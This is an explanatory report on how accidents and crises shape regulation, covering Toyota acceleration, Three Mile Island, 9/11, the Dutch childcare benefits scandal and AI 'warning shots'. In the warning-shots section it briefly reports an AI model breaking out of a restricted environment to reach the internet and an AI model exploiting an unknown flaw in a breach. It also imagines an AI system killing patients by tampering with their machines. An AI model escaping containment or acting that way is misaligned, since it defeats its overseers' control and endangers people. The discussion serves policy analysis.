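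NHTSA then planned to propose rules on override, keyless ignition and recorders by the end of 2011, according to Safety+Health's *NHTSA study clears Toyota of automobile defects*. It proposed the override rule in April 2012 and the recorder rule that December, but finalized neither. It withdrew the recorder proposal in 2019, when nearly all new cars already had recorders. Manufacturers also widely adopted override without a rule. The lack of final rules therefore probably reduced safety less than it might seem, but there is no federal standard for how well an override has to work.

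Such a standard might not have addressed Barr's concern. *More Auto Oversight Needed After Toyota Sudden Acceleration Problems, Panel Says* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2012) points out that NHTSA requires vehicles to have certain safety features but does not tell manufacturers how to build them. A rule like this could require the engine to idle when the driver brakes but still let the override depend on the software it is supposed to guard against.

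The National Academies reviewed the affair in *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics* (2012). The committee thought NHTSA was justified in closing its investigation, but found it "troubling" that the agency could not answer the public's concerns about electronics. It recommended a standing panel of outside experts and a long-term strategy for overseeing vehicle electronics. The committee's chair, Louis Lanzerotti, said it was unrealistic to expect NHTSA to employ people with all the necessary knowledge, according to Claims Journal's *Electronics in Autos Pose New Safety Issues* (2012).

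The committee also wanted more and better devices for recording malfunctions, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Report Tells U.S. Auto Safety Agency How to Keep Up*. This advice is useful whoever was right about Toyota. NASA had noted that nothing in the cars captured the state of the software before an incident, and such a record could have supported or refuted Barr's theory in Bookout's case. Expert advisers would help less if a manufacturer gave them false information, as Barr said had happened to NASA, so they would also need the power to check what they were told.

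### The Audi 5000 and the shift interlock

Americans had a similar scare in the 1980s over the Audi 5000. Drivers said the car shot forward or backward when they shifted out of Park, even though they were pressing the brake. In November 1986 the CBS program 60 Minutes broadcast their stories and showed an Audi whose accelerator pedal went down by itself. An expert witness had rigged the car by feeding compressed air into its transmission. A federal study published in 1989 attributed such incidents mainly to drivers pressing the wrong pedal, and NHTSA was still applying the study's principles when it investigated Toyota.

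By then Audi had begun fitting a shift interlock, which keeps the lever in Park until the driver presses the brake. It was effective against pedal errors because a driver who presses the accelerator by mistake can't move the lever. Incidents became less frequent in cars that had it, although fading publicity probably also reduced the number of reports. The interlock protected drivers equally well whether they blamed the transmission or accepted the federal study.

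The interlock has no effect once the car is moving. In the pedal errors that NHTSA examined in 2010, drivers pulling into parking spaces outnumbered those pulling out by two to one, and an interlock can help only those pulling out. Congress eventually required the device on new cars with automatic transmissions from September 2010, but it did so because children playing in parked cars had shifted them out of Park and the cars had rolled away.

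## Three Mile Island: an accident investigated before most of the rules were written

In 1979, a reactor partially melted down at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. No US commercial nuclear plant has had a more serious accident. American regulators had a good explanation of it before they wrote most of the new rules. Two weeks after the accident, President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The commission reported at the end of October, seven months after the meltdown.

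For several days people wrongly feared that a hydrogen bubble would blow the reactor apart, and many Americans later came to believe, also wrongly, that the accident had ended nuclear plant construction in their country. Most of the reforms followed from what investigators learned, but the emergency planning rules responded more to the fear and confusion of the first week.

### A stuck valve and a misleading gauge

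The accident began at about 4 a.m. on Wednesday, March 28, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses nuclear plants. Pumps failed in the non-nuclear part of the plant, cutting off the water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, but nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a shutdown. Pressure in the cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to let out steam. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open.

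A light in the control room indicated that the valve had closed, but it responded to the electrical signal sent to the valve, not to the valve's position. No instrument measured the water level in the vessel that held the fuel, because the vessel was always full in normal operation. The operators relied on the level in the pressurizer, a connected tank that controls the pressure. Since that level was high, they assumed that water covered the fuel.

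The operators worried that water from the emergency pumps would fill the pressurizer completely, so they cut back the flow. They also turned off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate as the pressure dropped. Both decisions made some sense if the valve was closed and the vessel was full. But the water was boiling away, and part of the fuel melted.

Very little radiation reached the public. The NRC estimates that the about two million people in the area received an average of 1 millirem, about a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Anyone at the edge of the site would have received less than 100 millirem, roughly what local people get from natural sources in a year.

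### The hydrogen bubble

The overheated metal around the fuel had reacted with steam to produce hydrogen, some of which collected in a bubble at the top of the reactor vessel. Over the weekend NRC officials considered whether it might explode, and the agency's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, discussed the bubble and a possible evacuation at a press conference. An explosion would have needed oxygen, but the vessel contained almost none because the abundant hydrogen recombined with any oxygen that radiation released from the water.

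On Tuesday, April 3, Harold Denton, the senior NRC official at the site, announced that the bubble was gone and that the agency no longer considered an explosion a significant problem. People could easily conclude that they had narrowly escaped one. *Three Mile Island: A Nuclear Crisis in Perspective*, by the NRC's historian, Walker, describes a letter to Denton from a first-grade class in nearby Middletown. The children knew him as the "man who let the air out of the bubble" and thanked him for saving hundreds of lives. The Kemeny Commission later called the fear of an explosion groundless and criticised the NRC for not trying to tell the public about its mistake.

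The false alarm thus came from the regulator, which had specialists but too little information. On Friday, as the NRC debated whether to recommend an evacuation, Hendrie said that he and Pennsylvania's governor, Richard Thornburgh, were "like a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions". The remark became public because the NRC had taped its closed meetings and congressional committees demanded the transcripts. Many news stories presented the transcripts as proof that officials had tried to deceive the public about the danger. Walker considers this a caricature of officials who were trying to be candid without spreading rumours. As a historian employed by the NRC, he had some reason to be generous to it, but the tapes record real confusion, and officials who did not know the state of the reactor could hardly have been concealing it.

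### Why the operators cut the water

"Operator error" would have been an accurate but shallow explanation. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the fundamental problems lay with people, not equipment, but by people it meant managers, trainers and regulators as well as the control room operators. In Deborah Stone's terms, this was a mechanical story, so the trainers share the responsibility.

Kemeny gave an example in recollections published in MIT Technology Review. A manufacturer's head of training told the commission that his most important improvement to the company's courses was banning engineers from teaching operators, because "engineers can't talk so that people can understand them". Operators trained this way might learn the procedures well and still not know what to do when a reactor did something the procedures did not cover.

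The commission also found that the accident had a precedent. In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at low power, and its operators found the open valve in about 20 minutes, before any fuel was damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to send clearer instructions to other plants, but no such instructions had reached Three Mile Island by March 1979.

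The commission's distinction between people and equipment was too neat, since a light that misleads operators is a fault in both. But it drew attention to why trained people had turned down a working safety system, a question that a search for the broken part would have missed.

The commission had what it needed to answer that question. It had a paid staff and power from Congress to compel testimony. The operators, unlike the crew of TWA 800, were alive to be questioned, and the plant's records had survived. The commission also had time, because the NRC could impose requirements under its existing licensing powers and didn't need Congress to pass a bill before interest faded. Independent investigators of AI incidents would also need money, legal powers and time.

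Even so, the account was incomplete. Nobody entered the reactor building until July 1980, and workers did not remove the top of the reactor vessel until July 1984, so the commission could not know exactly what had happened to the fuel. It could still recommend better training and instruments, because the evidence for them came from what people in the control room had seen and done.

### Matching the reforms to the causes

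The NRC formed a team of engineers and scientists in May 1979, without waiting for the Kemeny Commission to report. By July the team had recommended short-term changes, including 20 licensing requirements and three proposals for new rules, which plants were to carry out in two stages over 16 months, according to the NRC's *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Final Report*. The NRC expected to add more after the Kemeny Commission and the NRC's own special inquiry had reported. Acting early was less risky for the NRC than it had been for Congress after TWA 800, because the people drafting the requirements were also studying the evidence.

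Many of the changes on the NRC's list address specific failures in the accident. More reliable relief valves and backup water supplies make the first failures less likely. Better control room instruments help operators notice a stuck valve or a falling water level. Training that covers unusual combinations of failures helps them respond correctly even when one instrument gives a false reading. Any of these changes might have stopped the accident, since the fuel melted only because the valve, the instruments and the operators' response all failed.

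The NRC also had plants set up programmes to collect and share operating experience. Earlier programmes of this kind could have passed on the lesson of Davis-Besse. In 1979 the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the NRC calls the industry's own "policing" group. A second meltdown anywhere in the country would have threatened every company with a reactor, so well-run plants had a reason to put pressure on badly run ones. INPO answers to the companies it checks, so it works better as an addition to a public regulator than as a substitute.

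A few items on the list, including fire protection and programmes to keep workers from using drugs or alcohol on duty, have little connection to what went wrong. Neither fire nor intoxication played a part in the NRC's account of the accident. A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was a better justification for fire protection. Even after a good investigation, an agency can use the occasion to deal with other problems, and this is acceptable as long as nobody claims those measures would have prevented the accident.

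Carrying out the reforms took much longer than explaining the accident. GAO's *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission Should Report on Progress in Implementing Lessons Learned* (1985) found that six years after the accident, utilities had completed 84% of the tasks in the NRC's action plan at the 51 plants for which auditors obtained information. The NRC had given priority to the tasks likely to improve safety most, soonest and at the lowest cost, so the remaining 16% probably mattered less on average. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1999), by the watchdog group POGO, was more critical, arguing that the agency had let significant safety problems go unfixed for years. Both findings can be correct, since an agency may finish most of a long list while some of its hardest items remain.

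### Planning for an evacuation

Thornburgh advised pregnant women and families with preschool children to leave the area, but he never ordered a general evacuation. Many other people left on their own. Critics, including the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, said he should have evacuated everyone nearby. Civil defence officials complained that poor communications and a lack of state planning could have made a large evacuation "chaotic".

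Officials also improvised the supply of potassium iodide, a drug that keeps the thyroid gland from absorbing radioactive iodine. Walker recounts that federal officials could not find enough near Harrisburg, so they had a chemical company call in workers at about 1 a.m. on Saturday to make more. An Air Force jet left with the first 11,000 bottles that evening, and 225,000 more followed over the next five days.

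On April 3 Joseph Califano, the federal health secretary, urged giving the drug to everyone who might have less than 30 minutes' warning of a release, perhaps as far as ten miles from the plant. His advice relied partly on outdated information about the bubble, which Denton declared gone that same day. State health officials disagreed, and the bottles stayed in a warehouse. Federal guidelines recommended the drug at a radiation dose of 10,000 millirem, while the highest estimated exposure from the accident was about 80.

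Under rules adopted after the accident, plants must notify the NRC immediately of significant events and test their emergency plans several times a year, with state and local agencies taking part in drills. In 1980 the NRC also began requiring evacuation plans for the area within about ten miles of each plant. A joint task force of the NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency had already recommended a ten-mile planning zone in December 1978, three months before the accident.

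The evacuation planning rule was justified by the risk of worse accidents with the same causes, even though fear of an impossible explosion helped create support for it. Judged by this accident alone, the rule looks misdirected, because an evacuation plan could not have kept the fuel from melting and even a perfect evacuation would have spared the most exposed person less than 100 millirem. But the definition also covers other accidents with the same causes, and Three Mile Island was a near miss for a large release. If the operators had taken longer to restore cooling, more fuel would have melted, and the containment building might have failed. An evacuation plan could save many lives in a large release.

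Planning would also have reduced a harm that did occur. The Kemeny Commission found that the accident's main effect on health was mental distress, which contradictory advice from officials surely made worse. But even a good plan could have done harm if officials had used it to evacuate the region because of the bubble, exposing people to the risks of a hurried journey to escape a danger that did not exist. Emergency plans therefore depend on reliable information from the reactor, so the new instruments and the duty to notify the NRC are part of emergency planning too.

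### Did the safeguards work?

The nuclear industry presented the accident as a success. Birkland found that its representatives were much more willing to discuss Three Mile Island before Congress than oil companies were to discuss the *Exxon Valdez* spill. Unlike the spill, the accident had left no oiled birds, and by all accounts nobody had died. The representatives argued that "defence in depth", the use of several redundant layers of protection, had worked. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, the trade association's current fact sheet, likewise stresses that the accident caused no injuries or deaths.

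The industry was right about the result, since the containment building kept in nearly all the radiation. But emergency cooling was also a safeguard, and it was working until the operators turned it down. A company that saw the accident as proof that its safeguards worked would have had little reason to ask why the operators had done this. The industry did go on to found the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), so it was less complacent in practice than in its public message.

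### Why the orders stopped

Orders for new reactors in the United States had collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island, contrary to the belief that the accident killed nuclear construction there. Orders peaked at 41 in 1973 and had fallen to two by 1978, according to Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. Utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, whom Birkland quotes, conclude that by 1974 "the civilian nuclear option was, for all practical purposes, dead".

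Their evidence is largely political. Nuclear power had once had a reputation as cheap and safe, and a single congressional committee and an agency charged with promoting it had controlled policy. By the mid-1970s the public saw it as risky, several committees were involved, and the new NRC had a mandate to regulate. The later cancellations support the judgement that the industry was dead in 1974, though few people would have said so at the time, just after a record year for orders.

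Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, calculate that utilities cancelled about 40% of all abandoned reactors before 1979. They cancelled the other 60% or so in 1979 or later, so the figure alone cannot rule out a large effect from the accident. The paper's economic evidence is stronger. Electricity demand grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, but growth slowed to around 3% by the end of the decade. By 1979, a new plant took about twelve years to build. Over that time, 7% growth multiplies demand by 2.25, while 3% growth multiplies it by only 1.43, so a utility that had planned for the old rate would have far more capacity than it needed. Utilities usually aim for capacity 15–20% above peak demand, but from 1975 to 1984 they had 30–41% more than peak demand required.

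Interest rates also reached about 20% around 1980, which was ruinous for projects that borrowed heavily for a decade before selling any power. France, Germany and Britain had rising costs and delays too, without a comparable accident. Koomey and Hultman accept that the new safety rules made plants already under construction slower and more expensive to finish, and that regulators may sometimes have gone too far. They think the other causes together mattered more for new orders, but doubt that anyone can work out exactly how much each contributed.

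Opinion polls show a limited loss of support for nuclear power. In a New York Times–CBS poll, approval of building more plants fell from 69% in July 1977 to 46% in April 1979. Harris polling found a smaller drop, from 57% in October 1978 to 52% after the accident. The questions differed, but the contrast suggests that some of the decline came before the accident. In a Gallup survey soon after the accident, 65% opposed closing all operating reactors.

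After the 2011 Fukushima meltdowns, some commentators used this mistaken history to warn governments against responding as the United States had to Three Mile Island. They claimed that American nuclear power would have expanded in the 1980s without the rules that followed that accident. Anyone who accepts this account will overestimate how much the safety rules held back nuclear power and may oppose similar rules after the next accident, even if investigators have correctly identified its cause.

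## What studies of many accidents find about the laws that follow

People usually write about an accident because something about it was striking, often the public's misunderstanding of it. TWA 800 is famous partly because so many people thought it was bombed. Fewer people write about accidents that the public understood correctly and that led to a sensible rule or to none. Comparing many accidents can therefore give a more accurate picture of what usually happens.

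Their work also suggests that the public's beliefs about the cause may affect the law less than which proposals are ready and what the legislature has the power to enact. This hypothesis competes with the idea that a mistaken popular account produces a misdirected rule. If the hypothesis is right, correcting the popular account would improve the law only a little, and less than preparing better proposals would.

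### What Congress had the power to do

Some of the best evidence for the rival hypothesis comes from the narrow laws that Congress passed after the Columbine shooting. Birkland and Regina Lawrence compared the news media's explanations of the shooting with those in the Congressional Record, the official record of debates in Congress. The two were much alike, so the laws' narrowness can't be explained by members of Congress having considered fewer causes than everyone else.

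Birkland points instead to the limits on what Congress could do. The constitutional protection of free speech rules out strict controls on violent games and films. Local governments run the schools, so Congress can offer them money but can't easily tell them what to do. The National Rifle Association, the main lobby for gun owners, had enough influence to block effective gun control. Congress would probably have passed much the same law whether the public blamed video games or parents.

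Public beliefs about the cause of an incident can affect the law more when the obstacle to legislation is political than when it is constitutional. The Constitution barred Congress from censoring video games whatever voters believed, but some gun controls could have passed if enough members had wanted them.

The attacks of September 11, 2001 are a useful comparison because the public soon knew how they had worked. The hijackers carried weapons through airport checkpoints and forced their way into the cockpits. Congress dealt with the weaknesses they had exploited, in passenger screening and cockpit doors, but Birkland found that the attacks also revived a wide range of other ideas about aviation security, including better bomb detectors and tighter controls on airport employees. Specialists had discussed most of these ideas for years, and they already knew that hijackers could rush a cockpit.

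Congress also acted before anyone had investigated the attacks thoroughly. It passed the Patriot Act within weeks and created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002. The 9/11 Commission, which started work more than a year after the attacks, published its report in 2004.

One part of the reorganisation was misdirected. Birkland argues in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009) that the emergency response in New York and at the Pentagon had been reasonably good, given the scale of the attacks, and gave no reason to restructure the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates federal help after disasters. Congress nevertheless moved FEMA into the new department and took away its responsibility for preparedness. The FBI and the CIA, which were much better placed to prevent another attack, stayed outside the department. Birkland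 attributes this to FEMA being politically weaker and unable to rally enough supporters to resist.

Moving FEMA could not have prevented or detected the hijackings, and there is little reason to think it would have limited the harm. A rule can therefore be misdirected even when everybody understands how the event happened. Birkland thinks the move seriously weakened the country's ability to deal with natural disasters, and Congress returned preparedness work to FEMA in 2006, after Hurricane Katrina. But the agency had begun to decline before September 2001, and Katrina might have overwhelmed any agency, so the move's harm is hard to measure.

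Beliefs may still have played a part. Politicians and the media mostly described the attacks as an assault on America and its values, and much less often as a failure of aviation security. A new department for the whole "homeland" fits the first description better than the second.

### Dog bites and reactors

Public alarm is most likely to determine a law directly after a dog bites someone, because everybody understands the event and the remedy seems obvious. Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, which bans pit bull terriers and a few other types, has a reputation as a knee-jerk law. According to *Is it time to reform the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991* (2025), the High Court called it "a notoriously ill-conceived statute" in 2008, and Parliament has amended it twice.

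Lodge and Hood (2002), in *Pavlovian policy responses to media feeding frenzies*, examined whether such laws are reflexive by comparing recent dog policies in several Western European countries, then studying Germany and the United Kingdom in more depth. They found the stereotype of a reflexive response partly true. In certain political conditions, a single dog bite could confront policymakers with a "forced choice" and temporarily remove the usual obstacles to new policy, but national institutions still shaped the response. Public alarm may therefore explain why and when a government acts better than it explains what the government does.

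No two countries have quite the same dog-bite crisis, so their laws may differ partly because the events did. A single accident that many countries watch allows a cleaner comparison. Birkland notes that the 2011 Fukushima accident revived debates about nuclear power in both the United States and Europe, and that countries reached different conclusions. Germany decided to give up nuclear power, while the United States kept its reactors running. Germany had already passed a law to phase out its reactors in 2002, before a later government extended their lives, so it had a proposal ready. But many Germans had also distrusted nuclear power for decades. The comparison shows that the facts of an accident don't determine the law that follows, but it can't show how much the earlier proposal and the long-standing distrust each influenced Germany's decision.

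### Who wins the argument over blame

Research on political crises gives the public explanation of an event a larger role. In *Crisis exploitation* (2009), Boin, 't Hart and McConnell used 15 crises to study what they call framing contests, in which governments and their critics compete to establish their own version of what caused a crisis, who was responsible and what lesson to draw. Each side tries to escape blame, gain political strength and advance policies it already favours.

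An official inquiry can change a contest over blame because its findings carry more authority than either side's version. But it has to report in time, as the Kemeny Commission did after Three Mile Island and the NTSB did not after TWA 800. A politician's time in office and pressure from the media may also affect who gets blamed, perhaps more than skill in argument does.

In a later paper, *From Crisis to Reform* (2022), Boin and 't Hart warn that research gives little support for expecting crises to bring reform. They still think the prospects for reform depend partly on which interpretation of the crisis comes to dominate. Their view is evidence against a strong form of the rival hypothesis, in which beliefs about the cause hardly matter.

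But a proposed law can also shape what the public believes about an accident. Birkland observes that groups which favour a policy define the problem so that their policy looks like the answer. After an accident, an organisation that already wanted longer prison sentences has reason to talk about culprits, and one that wants new equipment will talk about old equipment. If the organisation's explanation spreads and its bill passes, the bill will seem to have resulted from the public's belief, even though the proposal led to that belief. A researcher who finds that laws tend to match popular explanations therefore still has to find out which came first.

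### Oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes

The most ambitious comparison is *Policy shock* (2017), a book of essays with ten historical case studies of offshore oil, nuclear power and finance in the United States, Europe and Japan. Its concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), quotes an earlier complaint by the political scientists Carpenter and Sin that the link between crises and regulation "remains virtually unexamined in empirical and historical analyses". The link does not always hold. The chapter suggests that American mass shootings and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy produced no significant regulatory change. The United States also adopted its Acid Rain Program in 1990 without a preceding crisis.

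Even classifying these examples takes judgement. Congress passed laws after Columbine and restored some of FEMA's functions after Katrina. Any tally of how often disasters lead to reform depends on whether those changes count as "significant".

*Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen 2014), a presentation from the same project, lists factors that separate significant change from cosmetic change. The first is how much a government had already invested in reforms that opponents had blocked, which fits the rival hypothesis. The list also includes the severity of the harm, the presence of villains and victims, how close to home the crisis seems, how effective the stories about it are, and whether similar events follow. Villains and stories are part of the popular account. The list supports the view that proposals and beliefs both matter, but it gives no weights, so it doesn't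 show which matters more.

Balleisen adds that the process often takes a decade or more, because causes are hard to assess and policies are hard to write and carry out. His example is the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. A long process leaves time to establish the technical causes before the rules are final. If a legislature passes a broad statute in the first year and an agency writes the detailed rules in the sixth, the agency can use evidence the legislature didn't have, but only within the powers the statute gave it.

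Crises also lead to different kinds of change. *Recalibrating Risk*, a companion presentation (Wiener, 2014), lists dismissals, closer monitoring, stricter standards, heavier penalties, reorganised institutions, research funding, economic incentives and greater reliance on private bodies such as insurers. A mistaken account of the crisis undermines some of these more than others. A stricter standard for the wrong component achieves nothing, and dismissing the wrong manager may make things worse, but closer monitoring can reveal a fault nobody has yet identified. A researcher who asks only whether a crisis led to regulation will miss this difference.

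### How the US set its first AI agenda

Officials formed an agenda on artificial intelligence while paying little attention to accidents. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, analysed 63 AI documents published between 2016 and 2020 that the federal government had selected as strategically important. Schiff read about 2,300 pages and labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs by the problems, solutions and events they mentioned.

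Nearly 96% of the focusing events in these documents were what Schiff calls traditional ones, such as technical advances, military developments and industry's adoption of AI. Only ten documents mentioned any scandal, disaster or protest, although the press had by then reported biased facial recognition, wrongful arrests, sexist hiring software and crashes of self-driving cars.

Of the 63 documents, 57 discussed ethics, but officials often failed to turn general concern into specific proposals. Schiff tentatively suggests that privacy fared better than inequality because people believed engineers could fix privacy problems. Concerns that were harder to solve with technology, or that conflicted with promoting innovation, made less progress. This resembles what happened after Columbine.

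Schiff labelled all the paragraphs alone, so nobody knows whether another reader would have labelled them the same way. Most of the documents came from the executive branch, and scandals may have influenced members of Congress more. Schiff also defined focusing events much more loosely than Birkland did, including gradual developments, so many of the events in the 96% would not count under Birkland's definition. The study period ended two years before the release of ChatGPT, so the results describe how officials thought about AI when few people had used it.

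### The argument over AI warning shots

People worried about catastrophic risks from AI often hope for, or at least expect, a "warning shot", an event that does limited harm but convinces the public and governments of a much larger danger. They disagree about whether one would lead to useful law.

The case in favour starts from the observation that people rarely act on an abstract risk. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* describes how its author knew that a bad diet was unhealthy but changed it only after seeing the results of a blood test. Governments sometimes do the same. Within five months of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, they had negotiated two international conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance. The Soviet Union had at first kept the accident quiet, and other countries learned of it only after workers at a Swedish plant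 detected the radiation, so a duty to notify made sense whatever had caused the explosion. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and lawyers to draft the conventions, which supports the view that preparation matters.

Elmore (2025), founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, argues in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that the default result of an AI disaster is confusion, and that an event works as a warning only for people who already have a framework for understanding it. Elmore imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive care patients by tampering with their machines. Reports would come from one hospital at a time, and people might first blame a power cut or a faulty software update. By the time investigators found the real cause, many people would have settled on another explanation or lost interest.

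*Will there be warning shots*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, contrasts AI systems that behave in ways nobody predicted with the Apollo 1 spacecraft, in which a fire killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to work out what had gone wrong and correct it. If investigators can't explain an AI system's behaviour, there may be no settled technical account to replace the popular one.

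*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) makes a more systematic argument, listing eight conditions for a successful warning shot. Its authors want an immediate halt to the development of more capable general AI. The event has to be likely, come early enough, make a strong impression, happen suddenly and surprise people. The public has to blame AI for it and respond to further development with hostility rather than enthusiasm, and somebody has to have a suitable policy ready. Several plausible events fail at least one condition. For example, people might never learn that AI had helped to create a pandemic, and if they did, governments might respond by using more AI to prepare for the next one.

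The paper states that it is not critical for AI to have actually been responsible for the disaster. This may well be correct as a prediction about politics. But a halt justified by a disaster that AI did not cause would be misdirected, even if there were other good reasons for a halt. It would also be fragile, since opponents could attack the whole law by publishing the investigators' report.

*What Makes a Warning Shot* (2026) examines why politicians reacted to the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, when they had mostly ignored similar events. In April 2026 Anthropic had disclosed, deep inside a 244-page document, that its model Claude Mythos Preview had broken out of a restricted environment and reached the open internet. Attackers using commercial AI systems had also broken into nine Mexican government agencies and stolen hundreds of millions of records. The post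 suggests that the Hugging Face breach made a better story and that the AI companies stressed its importance. The breach was also more serious in one respect, because OpenAI's model had found and used a previously unknown software flaw. There are too few events to tell how much each difference mattered.

The two sides partly agree. One reader replied to Elmore that campaigners should keep finished proposals ready for windows of opportunity, and Elmore agreed. *Preparing for a warning shot* likewise argues that advance work is needed, especially on ambiguous events, and that almost nobody is doing it. All of them accept a good part of the rival hypothesis, since they expect a shock to help whoever has prepared for it. But Elmore's hospital example suggests that a good proposal may not be adopted if the public thinks the problem was a power cut.

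### How famous cases mislead

None of this research was designed to measure how often a mistaken account of an accident leads to a misdirected rule, and the choice of cases could badly distort any estimate. Suppose the public misunderstood 400 of 1,000 accidents, and 10% of both the misunderstood accidents and the others led to a misdirected rule. Misunderstanding then makes no difference to the rate, and 40 misdirected rules follow misunderstood accidents while 60 follow the others.

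Now suppose that authors prefer stories in which a public mistake leads to a foolish law, so they write about half of those 40 accidents but only one in twenty of the rest. Their books and articles will cover 38 misunderstood accidents, 20 of which led to a misdirected rule, and 30 accidents that people understood, three of which did. Readers will see misdirected rules after 53% of the misunderstood accidents and 10% of the others, and they will naturally conclude that misunderstanding produces bad law.

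Academic studies have a related problem in how they choose cases. Balleisen and colleagues deliberately chose crises that were usually followed by some regulatory change. That is reasonable for studying how rules change, but it can't show why other crises changed nothing. Birkland concedes that scholars who study fields prone to disaster may in some ways select their cases by outcome.

Hindsight also makes these cases hard to classify. To call the popular account mistaken, a researcher has to compare it with a technical account, which may itself have changed. For example, the genetic evidence on the whooping cough vaccine came twenty years after Congress passed its vaccine injury law, so calling that case a public mistake may be unfair to the legislators. Whether the public was mistaken about Toyota still depends on how much weight one gives to NASA and to Barr.

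Hindsight also makes the rival hypothesis look stronger than it is. Members of Congress introduce thousands of bills every two years, and most fail, so anyone who searches backwards from a law will probably find an older proposal that resembles it. A fairer test would be to list every proposal that existed the day before the accident and check which ones passed. If Congress had 40 proposals and chose the three that matched the popular explanation, the public's beliefs had a large influence, even though all three predated the accident.

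The hardest thing to establish is what law would have passed if the public had understood the accident correctly. Researchers might compare states where the public heard different explanations of the same accident, or follow one bill through its drafts to see whether the text changed when the explanation did. Drafting dates also help, because a text finished before an accident cannot have come from a misunderstanding of it, although the misunderstanding may still be why legislators passed it. The drafting date of the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill linked to the Hugging Face breach, matters for this reason.

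## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the rules on government algorithms

For more than a decade, until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused parents of childcare benefit fraud, stopped their payments and demanded thousands of euros back. It did this to tens of thousands of parents, some of whom had made only tiny mistakes, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Marriages broke up, people lost their homes, and social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

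Parliamentary inquiries put most of the blame for the scandal on politicians, officials and judges, who for years let one small error cost a family a whole year's benefit. Many people instead remember it as the work of a racist algorithm. The tax authority did use a discriminatory computer model to choose which benefit claims its staff should check. The scandal had no single moment of failure, unlike a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown, so people could tell very different stories about it without saying anything false.

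### How a small mistake became a large debt

Childcare benefit, introduced in 2005, covers part of a family's childcare costs, and the parents pay the rest. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a report by a committee of the House of Representatives, describes an "all or nothing" approach to errors. If parents had not paid their full share, or had left out a signature, the tax authority reclaimed the benefit for the entire year.

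Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year, the benefit covers 90% of it, and the parents pay only €900 of the €1,200 they owe. Under a proportionate rule, they would be entitled to 90% of the €11,700 actually spent and would have to return €270. Under the "all or nothing" rule, they had to return the full €10,800. The poorest parents received the largest benefits, so they faced the largest debts.

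The authority refused personal repayment plans to parents it considered guilty of malice or gross negligence, often merely because they had reported late that childcare had stopped. These parents had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments, or €450 a month in this example. Those who couldn't pay risked losing their cars or homes.

The law did not explicitly require any of this. In 2009 the government's own lawyer advised that the authority could reduce a benefit in proportion to the error, and called the strict reading only "arguable". The authority chose the strict reading, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted it. After the court upheld the practice again in December 2012, officials told the junior minister responsible that they had no legal alternative. Legislators had also rejected a hardship clause for extreme cases, which the Council of State's advisory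 department recommended in 2004. The cabinet thought exceptions would disrupt a system that had to process benefits mechanically.

### Investigating parents in groups

In 2013 the media revealed that a Bulgarian gang had used fake addresses to collect Dutch housing and healthcare benefits. The public understood this fraud well enough, but the government's response also covered very different cases. The team it set up to find organisers of benefit fraud also investigated childcare organisations. When the tax authority suspected an organisation, it could stop benefits for every parent who used it before checking any of them individually.

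Officials assumed, without data, that 80% of such parents were in the wrong and 20% were innocent. In the CAF 11 case, they treated parents as potential fraudsters even though investigators had found no evidence of fraud at the childcare organisation.

Ministers received several warnings. Victims wrote to a minister in December 2013. In March 2017 an official argued internally for compensating the CAF 11 parents, but nobody told the junior minister, Eric Wiebes. That August the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families. The next month Wiebes nevertheless told parliament that there was no evidence the parents had suffered unnecessarily, an answer he later called idiotic. His successor at first regarded CAF 11 as an isolated case.

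The Council of State finally abandoned "all or nothing" in October 2019, and the government introduced proportionate payments that December.

### What the risk model did

From April 2013 to November 2019, the model ran every month before the authority paid out benefits. It scored new applications and changes to existing ones on dozens of indicators, such as income and number of children, and staff checked those it rated most likely to contain errors. The model learned from earlier applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament, explains that staff, not the model, made every decision about whether someone was entitled to a benefit.

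The Dutch data protection authority's *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021) found that the model had unlawfully used nationality as an indicator from at least March 2016 to October 2018. The decision imposed fines totalling €2.75 million for this and two other violations. The other violations were that the tax authority had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities without needing them and had used nationality in searches for organised fraud. The data protection authority judged the use of nationality in both the model and the searches discriminatory, and the finance minister accepted the findings.

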